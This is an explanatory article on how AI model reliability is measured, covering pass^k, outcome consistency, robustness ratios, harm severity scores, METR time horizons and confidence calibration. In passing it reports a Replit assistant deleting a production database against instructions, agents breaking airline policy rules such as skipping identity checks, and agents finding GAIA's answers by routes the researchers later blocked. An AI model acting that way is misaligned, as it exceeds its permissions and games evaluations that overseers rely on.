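# Headline reliability metrics for AI models and the problem of reporting their uncertainty

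## What a headline score says and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to test and compare AI models. Developers announcing a new model usually give one figure per benchmark, most often accuracy, which is the share of the model's attempts that counted as correct. Headline metrics are the few figures people use to announce models, rank them or decide which to buy. Reliability, which is distinct from average success, covers how consistently a system behaves when someone repeats a request and how well it copes with changed conditions, signals its own likely errors and avoids severe failures. A model can become more accurate without becoming more reliable, and a reader cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone whether this has happened.

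### How evaluators make a score

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes the structure that evaluations share in most areas of AI. Evaluators give a system many examples of a task, score each answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and summarize the scores with a figure such as percentage accuracy. Each example is called an item, and each attempt by a model at an item is called a run.

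Testing an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task, takes more equipment than testing a model on multiple-choice questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this equipment. A harness gives the model its instructions and tools, records each step and collects the results, so a test of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. If the task is to book a flight, the grader should check the database for a reservation rather than rely on the agent's message that "Your flight has been booked".

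The grader can be program code, another AI model or a person. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A model handles open-ended answers better, though its verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human experts are the usual standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. Any of them can be wrong about what counts as success. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), which tested 22 models at Stanford University, found that the official script for GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, did not recognise many of the formats in which models gave their chosen letter and had to be rewritten.

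The last step is averaging, which discards information at two levels. Within one benchmark, it combines results for easy and hard items, or for different groups of people. Burnell gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Across benchmarks, the average depends on which tests the evaluator includes. Xu and colleagues took at most 1,000 items from each of five benchmarks and ranked models by the mean of the five scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. But Claude scored highest on two of the five benchmarks, and other models led on two more. Gemini ranked first mainly because of its score in competition mathematics, so leaving that benchmark out could have changed the winner.

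Agent benchmarks have typically run each item once, but some recent ones use several runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, runs each task five times, averages the results for each task, and then averages those means over 100 tasks, so that every task counts equally. It also reports the number of tasks on which an agent earned full credit all five times.

### Who publishes scores

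Developers publish their own figures in launch announcements and model cards, the documents that describe a new model. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gave it 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). TecAdmin advises readers to treat such figures as claims, not independent tests.

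Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator that runs its own tests, combines nine evaluations into an "Intelligence Index", and small differences on it make news. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) led with the model's narrow win over Claude Opus 5.5, by 59 to 58. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place with 65, and that Google and Anthropic both cite the index.

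Leaderboards rank many models continuously, and some leaderboards have no answer key. On Arena, users vote on the outputs of models with hidden names, and the site turns the votes into a rating. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 ± 5 from 28,856 votes. The summary counts gaps within the margin of error as ties and notes that votes reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability. Developers can have a model tested anonymously on Arena before release. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, such a model's rating stays preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release.

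### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents take the same benchmark of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and fails the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 probability of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%.

If each agent attempts every task five times, Agent A succeeds every time on eight tasks and never on the other two, so its chance of succeeding all five times on a task averages 0.80. Agent B's chance is 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33 on every task.

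| Average chance per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five attempts all succeed | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 0.80 | more than 0.99 |

Agent B would be a poor choice for a customer-service desk, where each customer gets one answer and expects the same treatment as the last customer. Agent A's owner can find out which two tasks it fails and give them to a person, which isn't possible with Agent B because its failures aren't confined to particular tasks. Agent B is better wherever a program can check each attempt and discard the failures, because it will almost always succeed within five tries, while further tries never help Agent A.

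Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time, but this holds only if the rate is 75% on every task. An agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average, but it would pass three runs in a row on 75% of tasks. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. They may succeed nine times in ten on one task and half the time on another. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these cases.

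### Four properties that accuracy leaves out

Agents A and B differ in consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here means only that failures have limited consequences. The researchers, at Princeton University, took the list from safety engineering. They surveyed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and found the same four concerns under different names.

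Consistency means repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund request three times out of five and refuses it twice, with nothing changed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors because a protection system has to act within a known time whenever it is needed.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a travel agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM". Makers of aircraft equipment test for the physical version of this problem by exposing their hardware to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.

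A system is predictable if people can foresee where it will fail, or if it gives a usable warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways a reactor can fail. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a confidence estimate that matches its results. Suppose a software team lets an agent block any code change that it is more than 85% sure contains a bug. If the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct only 55% of the time, it will block many sound changes.

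Severity is the easiest to overlook, because graders usually score every failure as zero. Two file-management agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, while one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes documents. Aviation regulators set separate targets by consequence, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

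Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with engineering has limits. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands on the system and a bounded set of operating conditions. AI agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the websites and instructions it will encounter. Agents therefore have no established equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, and the researchers offer their four properties as a working basis for measurement.

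Separate reliability metrics would be redundant for a model that never failed, since it would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues grant this but answer that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability ceased to matter for high-stakes autonomous work, though this range is a judgement, not a measurement. They have some evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, having found only small gains in reliability on two benchmarks across 15 models and 24 months of releases. A better objection to the metrics is that more consistency is not always an improvement, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless.

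Reporting several properties side by side is an older idea. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, measured calibration (whether confidence matches the rate of success) and robustness beside accuracy for 30 models. One model had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the test included small disturbances such as typing errors. A year later Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, dropped both measures and cut the number of repetitions from three to one. They explained that robustness had correlated well with accuracy, and that many newer models no longer disclosed the probabilities from which HELM had calculated calibration. The correlation holds for models in general, but a reader who relies on it could miss an exception like the one above. The missing probabilities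 are less of an obstacle now, since evaluators can ask a model to state its confidence, as Rabanser and colleagues do. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026.

### The model's uncertainty and the evaluator's

In this field, "uncertainty" can mean a model's uncertainty about an answer or an evaluator's uncertainty about a score. A model expresses uncertainty about a single item by stating its confidence or answering "I don't know", and evaluators can check this against the results. Even if the model never expresses doubt, the evaluator is still uncertain about the score, having seen only some of the possible items and runs.

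Agent B shows how large the evaluator's share can be. In a single run of the ten-task benchmark, B has only about a 30% chance of scoring exactly 80%. It has about an 11% chance of solving all ten tasks and about a 12% chance of solving six or fewer. Someone who saw only one run could easily mistake B for a much better or much worse agent than A.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with human reasoners on 37 questions. The best estimate put OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for variation between runs, the small number of questions and a sample of only five people, the researchers were 95% confident only that the model was at the 86th percentile or higher. That range does not measure how sure GPT-5 was of its answers.

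Using more test items and running the test more times narrows the range around a model's score, but doesn't make the model's confidence match its accuracy any better. An evaluator with thousands of items can measure a model's accuracy precisely even if the model is confident in its wrong answers. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its February 2026 report AI 800-3 on the evaluator's uncertainty and intended it for developers and procurers as well as evaluators. The phrase "95% confident" can describe either the evaluator's confidence in a score or the model's confidence in an answer, so a report should state which.

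### Why the choice of headline matters

The right figure for a buyer depends on who catches the errors. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. A buyer can also be held liable for wrong answers. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fare refunds, a tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Sellers have begun to compete on reliability. Tom's Hardware suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon's first place on a test of factual recall and hallucination (inventing false facts) could be a selling point with governments and institutions, although it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

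Regulators and public bodies face this problem when they set conditions for use. A rule requiring 80% accuracy would admit both of the file-management agents above. Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before leaving a restricted trial, as in aircraft certification, but warn against treating a pass as sufficient proof that a system is fit to deploy. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient as an evaluation objective" and urges NIST to widen the guidance beyond capability. NIST (2026) also named business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of AI evaluation reports when it sought comments on a further draft in August.

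Developers build models to score well on headline metrics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that nearly all the influential benchmarks it examines mark answers simply as right or wrong. Under such a rule, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering that it does not know. Of the leaderboard evaluations the paper reviews, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer who wants the top score on the others therefore has a reason to train a model to guess, even when users would rather it said that it does not know.

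## Measuring repeated success, robustness and severe failure

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four properties into twelve metrics and calculated them for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026. Three of the metrics concern the confidence a model states. For the other nine, an evaluator runs the same tasks repeatedly, alters them in controlled ways, and checks each run's record for broken rules.

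### The test procedure

The researchers chose two benchmarks that make different demands on an agent. GAIA has 165 questions that require the agent to browse the web, open files and reason in several steps, and its grader compares the final answer with a stored one. In the airline tasks of τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them under the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

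Every model attempted each task five times under the same conditions, for a total of 955 runs per model before any disturbance was introduced. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. Runs still differed, partly because the servers that host a model round numbers slightly differently as their load changes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer this setting and ran with their providers' defaults, so their results are not quite comparable with those of the other models.

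To test sensitivity to wording, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five new versions of each request. It was told to imitate the way people type, with abbreviations such as "pls", small typos and unfinished sentences, while keeping all the information. The filter, as described, removes stray formatting and any version shorter than ten characters, but does not check whether the meaning has changed. In one of the researchers' own examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names both France and Paris, which gives away two steps that the agent was supposed to work out. A rewording could also lose a detail and make the task harder. The metric therefore reflects the paraphrasing model's mistakes as well as the agent's sensitivity to wording.

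The researchers then made the tools unreliable by giving each call a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault. Timeouts and server errors made up 55% of the faults, rate limits and network failures another 35%, and incomplete, malformed or empty responses the rest. In the researchers' pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the three retries have a 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 chance of succeeding. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees an error on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no errors in about 65% of its runs. If the real code works like the pseudocode, a high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent can cope with a tool that keeps failing.

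In another set of runs, the researchers changed the format of the data but not its content. On τ-bench, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the tool's reply had an extra layer of structure. On GAIA, they also changed the question itself, such as by writing a date in another format.

Finally, GPT-4o checked the full record of each run for broken rules. The rules for τ-bench forbid wrong refund amounts, changes the customer did not request, access to an account without a proper identity check, and exceptions granted under emotional pressure. GPT-4o had to quote evidence for every violation, and its instructions listed cases it should not flag, such as an agent refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent can complete its task and still break a rule. Rabanser and colleagues describe one that skips the identity check because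 the caller has volunteered a booking number. The caller is the real customer, but someone who had guessed the number could have gained access the same way.

### Succeeding every time

The all-k success rate, written pass^k, is the share of items on which a model succeeds in all k runs. It came into use with τ-bench and is the strict counterpart of pass@k, the share of items on which a model succeeds in at least one of k runs.

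If an evaluator has exactly k runs per task, pass^k is the share of tasks without a failure. With more than k runs, the evaluator can use all of them. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, a task with four successes in five runs has ten possible pairs of runs, six of which contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.60.

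It is tempting to take a shortcut and raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives higher values:

| k | Counting sets of k runs | Observed rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25, but the square of the rate observed over five runs averages 0.30. Counting the share of k-run groups in which every run succeeded gives the right answer on average, but it requires at least k runs, so five runs are not enough to calculate pass^8 this way.

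Pass^k suits a buyer who needs the same job done correctly every time. It never rises as k grows, so a figure reported without its k can't be interpreted. It also combines ability and consistency in one number. A pass^5 of 40% could come from an agent that never solves the other 60% of tasks, or from one that solves most of them four times in five.

### Outcome consistency and the correction to it

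Outcome consistency is meant to separate the two. It measures how much repeated runs of a task agree, whether they succeed or fail. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is (2p̂ − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if its results split evenly.

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the probability that two independent attempts disagree (one succeeds and the other fails) is 2p(1 − p). The formula, (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, equals 1 minus twice that probability. For p = 0.8, two attempts disagree 32% of the time, so the formula gives 1 − 2(0.32) = 0.36.

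The paper's preprint used a different formula, which was wrong. It divided the variance of the results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. For four successes in five runs, p̂ is 0.8. The squared distance from 0.8 is 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for the failure, or 0.80 in total. The preprint divided this total by 4, one less than the number of runs, to get a variance of 0.20. Statisticians do this when they estimate a population's variance from a sample. Since p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.16, the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which the code then raised to 0.

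Every task with mixed results scored zero, because with K runs the ratio is always K/(K − 1), which is greater than 1. The preprint's score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. An agent that failed a task once in five runs therefore got the same score on it as one that failed twice.

In the corrected version, the researchers divide the total of 0.80 by 5 to get 0.16, then divide by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. The ratio is 0.64 and the score is 0.36. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the team's current results, explains the fix as a change in how the variance is estimated, from dividing by K − 1 to dividing by K. That change alone would have made the ratio 0.16/0.16 = 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The metric works because the variance is now divided by 0.25. Four readers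 had independently told the team about the mistake. Princeton's *Methodology*, the companion page of definitions, gives the preprint formula, so evaluators should use the one in the final paper.

Even the corrected score depends on how many times the evaluator runs each task. Suppose that K runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The observed rate p̂ then has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected score is

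(2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The first term is the agent's real consistency on the task, and the second is an upward bias that shrinks as K grows. A task on which the agent has a 0.5 chance of success should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.5 with two. With a single run, every task scores 1. Agent B, which has a 0.8 chance of success on every task, has a true consistency of 0.36. An evaluator would report about 0.57 for it after running each task three times, and about 0.42 after ten.

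The Princeton team defends the corrected formula by saying that it only describes the runs they observed and does not estimate anything beyond them. This is reasonable as long as everyone uses five runs. To compare results from different numbers of runs, an evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. This gives the same result as keeping the preprint's variance, which divides by K − 1, and dividing it by 0.25 instead of the preprint's denominator.

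| Successes in five runs | Preprint | Corrected | Corrected, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The negative value is needed for the average over many tasks to be correct, and only that average is worth interpreting. On the tracker, the highest outcome consistency would fall from 0.87 to 0.84 and the lowest from 0.55 to 0.44.

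### Consistent failure

An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure distinct from accuracy, but it can mislead anyone who reads the metric alone. The last of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. Only the four most accurate agents score higher on consistency.

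Part of that 0.80 follows from the agent's low accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)<sup>2</sup>, because a low average limits how much its results can vary between runs. The minimum is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy and 0 at 50%. The agent with the lowest consistency on the tracker has an accuracy of 50.3%.

An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the guaranteed minimum from the score and dividing by 1 minus that minimum. The result is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than chance. With enough runs, it would be 1 for Agent A, which always solves the same eight tasks in ten, and 0 for Agent B. Applying this correction to the tracker's rounded figures moves the last agent from fifth place to about twelfth. More simply, the evaluator can report the shares of tasks that an agent always,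 sometimes and never solved, which readers can understand without a formula.

### Paths and costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, which matters to an auditor who has to approve the procedure or an engineer who may have to undo it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation in two ways.

The first compares how often each type of action occurs. Suppose one run consists of 80% searches and 20% edits, and another of 60% searches and 40% edits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.03 for this pair on a scale from 0 to 1. The final paper subtracts the divergence from 1, which gives a consistency of 0.97. Princeton's page of definitions instead uses the square root of the divergence, which gives 0.81, and compares only successful runs. Anyone who quotes a trajectory score should therefore say which version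 they used.

The other measure depends on the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer one. If one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another searches, edits, reads and tests, matching them takes two replacements across four steps, so the consistency is 0.5. The first measure would give these runs 1 because they used the same actions.

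Resource consistency measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary across runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation by the mean, then averages these ratios over the resources and raises e to the negative of that average. An average ratio of 0.5 gives a score of e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Such an agent would be hard to budget for even if all its answers were correct.

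### Three robustness ratios

Prompt, environment and fault robustness are each the agent's accuracy under that type of disturbance divided by its accuracy in ordinary runs, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.90.

Fault robustness is a ratio, so it doesn't show how accurate an agent was to begin with. Eight of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker have a fault robustness of 1.00, but their accuracies range from 16.7% to 80.0%. The least accurate of these fails five tasks in six whether or not its tools work, yet it gets the same robustness score as the most accurate. It may also face an easier test, because the few tasks a weak agent can solve are probably short, with few tool calls that could fail.

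Ratios can also be unfair to weak agents. A loss of five percentage points lowers the score to 0.94 for an agent that starts at 80%, but to 0.70 for one that starts at 16.7%. Capping the ratio at 1 hides cases in which an agent did better with the disturbance than without it, and those cases would help readers judge how much of the ratio is due to chance. Evaluators can make all these problems visible by reporting both accuracies beside the ratio.

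### Broken rules and their severity

Compliance is the share of tasks on which the judge found no violation. Harm severity is calculated only from the tasks with violations. The judge scores each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the scores into low, medium and high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each task receives the weight of its worst error. Harm severity is 1 minus the average weight, so despite its name, a higher value means milder harm.

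The conversion makes errors look milder than the judge rated them. The judge's instructions label scores from 6 to 8 "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers' scale counts these scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Scores between 3.5 and 5.5, which the instructions label "medium", count as low. Only scores above 8 get full weight, and the instructions reserve that range for errors such as destroying data or compromising a system. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a bank might reasonably give exposed customer data full weight.

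The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those violations. One agent on the tracker has a compliance of 0.94 and a harm severity of 0.47, so its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 = 0.97. This score looks nearly perfect, even though the agent broke a rule on about one task in 17.

Multiplying frequency by severity also gives very different agents the same score. An agent that commits a trivial violation on 12% of tasks scores 0.97, and so does one that commits a catastrophic violation on 3% of them. Because averages hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a condition that an agent must meet. For that purpose, separate figures for frequency and severity are more useful than the combined one, and a count of the most serious violations would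 be better still.

### What the tests found

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. For the final version, the researchers blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers and then added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. They concede that the test procedure or the benchmarks' difficulty may also contribute.

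They report that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, and suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. The tracker's data support this better for the sequence of actions an agent takes than for its results. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has the second-lowest consistency in the order of its actions. But the four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87, and the top three of those still lead after the correction for accuracy described above. A buyer who cares only about results could reasonably conclude that the best agents have become more consistent.

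Agents were much better at choosing the same kinds of action each time than at performing them in the same order. Some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, and the researchers attributed this to the models failing them every time. But costs became less predictable on these questions for most models, and the Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them.

Agents were less robust to rewording than to technical faults or changes in their environment. Averaged over the 15 agents on the tracker, prompt robustness is 0.86, compared with 0.97 for fault robustness and 0.95 for environment robustness. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is reworded. It is less surprising given that the fault test has built-in retries, which kept most faults from reaching the agent. The researchers say that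 their tests cover only some of the disturbances that occur in practice and leave out changes such as a new version of a tool. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench's customer service tasks, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, while in GAIA's web tasks, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search.

Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation in every model was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund. The researchers describe the remaining violations as mostly low to moderate in severity, but this is hard to reconcile with the tracker's median harm severity of 0.47. Lower scores are worse on this scale, so 0.47 means an average weight slightly worse than medium. For the best agents, the average is also based on very few cases, since an agent that complies on 99% of tasks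 has only one or two violations in every 191 tasks.

### Limits and independent checks

The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness could produce a different reliability profile. On τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers warn that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that the AI judge has its own reliability problems.

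A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended accepting the earlier version, which covered 14 models. The reviewer mainly objected that the overall score depends heavily on how the metrics are weighted, although a bank and a research assistant care about different failures, and that the confidence metrics rely on models' self-reports. As smaller points, the reviewer noted that the study does not fully establish how reliable the AI judge of harm is, and asked whether the metrics are independent, because a score built from correlated metrics counts the same strength twice.

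Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, separately tested the effect of wording on ten small open-weight models, with one to eight billion parameters, across five benchmarks. Unlike the Princeton procedure, theirs used short questions and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four versions of the prompt. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B, a model almost twice its size. Across all ten models, size was only weakly related to the gap, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.47 depending on the benchmark. This fits the finding that sensitivity to wording varies widely between models, although models this small are a poor guide to the largest ones.

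Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked five models to reason before answering a set of science questions, and measured average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. The drop came from the scoring code, which read only the first character of each response and expected an answer letter, but the responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". A program that searched the same responses for the final answer brought the average back to 76%. Evaluators should therefore read some of the failed responses before reporting that a model is fragile. GAIA's grader also requires an exact match, apart from small differences in formatting, so a prompt that changes how an agent phrases its answer could lower the score in the same way.

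### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, builds a required success rate into its headline figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the horizon at 80% success.

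Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success equals the chosen rate.

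The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested on a newer set, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it changed the set, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

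On the fitted logistic curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% horizon. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over that range, or by a factor of about 1.5 per doubling. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about seven seconds. That extrapolation is unreliable because the curve was fitted to much longer tasks, but it illustrates why a 50% horizon of several hours does not show what work an agent can do unsupervised.

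An 80% horizon is a stricter measure of average success, but it still cannot distinguish Agent A from Agent B. METR runs each task repeatedly, so its data could show the difference.

The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 falls within the flat stretch, so a small change in the success rate would change the horizon a lot.

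At the long end, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also find that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, 20 November 2026).

Success rates appear to be lower in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% chance of completing work that takes a person about three hours. The comparison is loose, since the models come from different companies and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like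 these that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, because a benchmark favours clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. OpenAI's results also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. A buyer whose tasks are messier than METR's will probably find that the 80% horizon is shorter than the published one, but would have to measure it on those tasks to know how much shorter.

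## Measuring whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong

An agent that fails one task in five is much easier to use if users can tell in advance which tasks it will probably fail. The three remaining metrics of Rabanser and colleagues test whether the agent's own confidence provides this information. Each compares the agent's confidence in a run, a number between 0 and 1, with whether the run succeeded. A model can also warn its user by declining to answer, but evaluators need a different kind of score to credit this.

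### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent the full record of its run and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, considering, for example, whether it had met errors or found the task ambiguous. If the software could not read a number in the reply, it substituted an estimate based on the number of errors during the run.

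Evaluators can also use the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, they can look up the probability of the letter the model chose. On an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and look up the probability of the word "True", a method known as P(True).

A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.8. Asking ten times takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further options, both of which need training data: a second model that predicts whether an answer is right, and a small classifier that uses the first model's internal states as input.

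Rabanser and colleagues call self-assessment the only method available to people who use the leading models through standard interfaces, because those interfaces do not expose token probabilities. But these users can also run a task several times and check whether the results agree, and the researchers already had five runs of every task. Self-assessment makes more sense for an agent that issues refunds, because a company cannot issue the same refund five times to compare the results.

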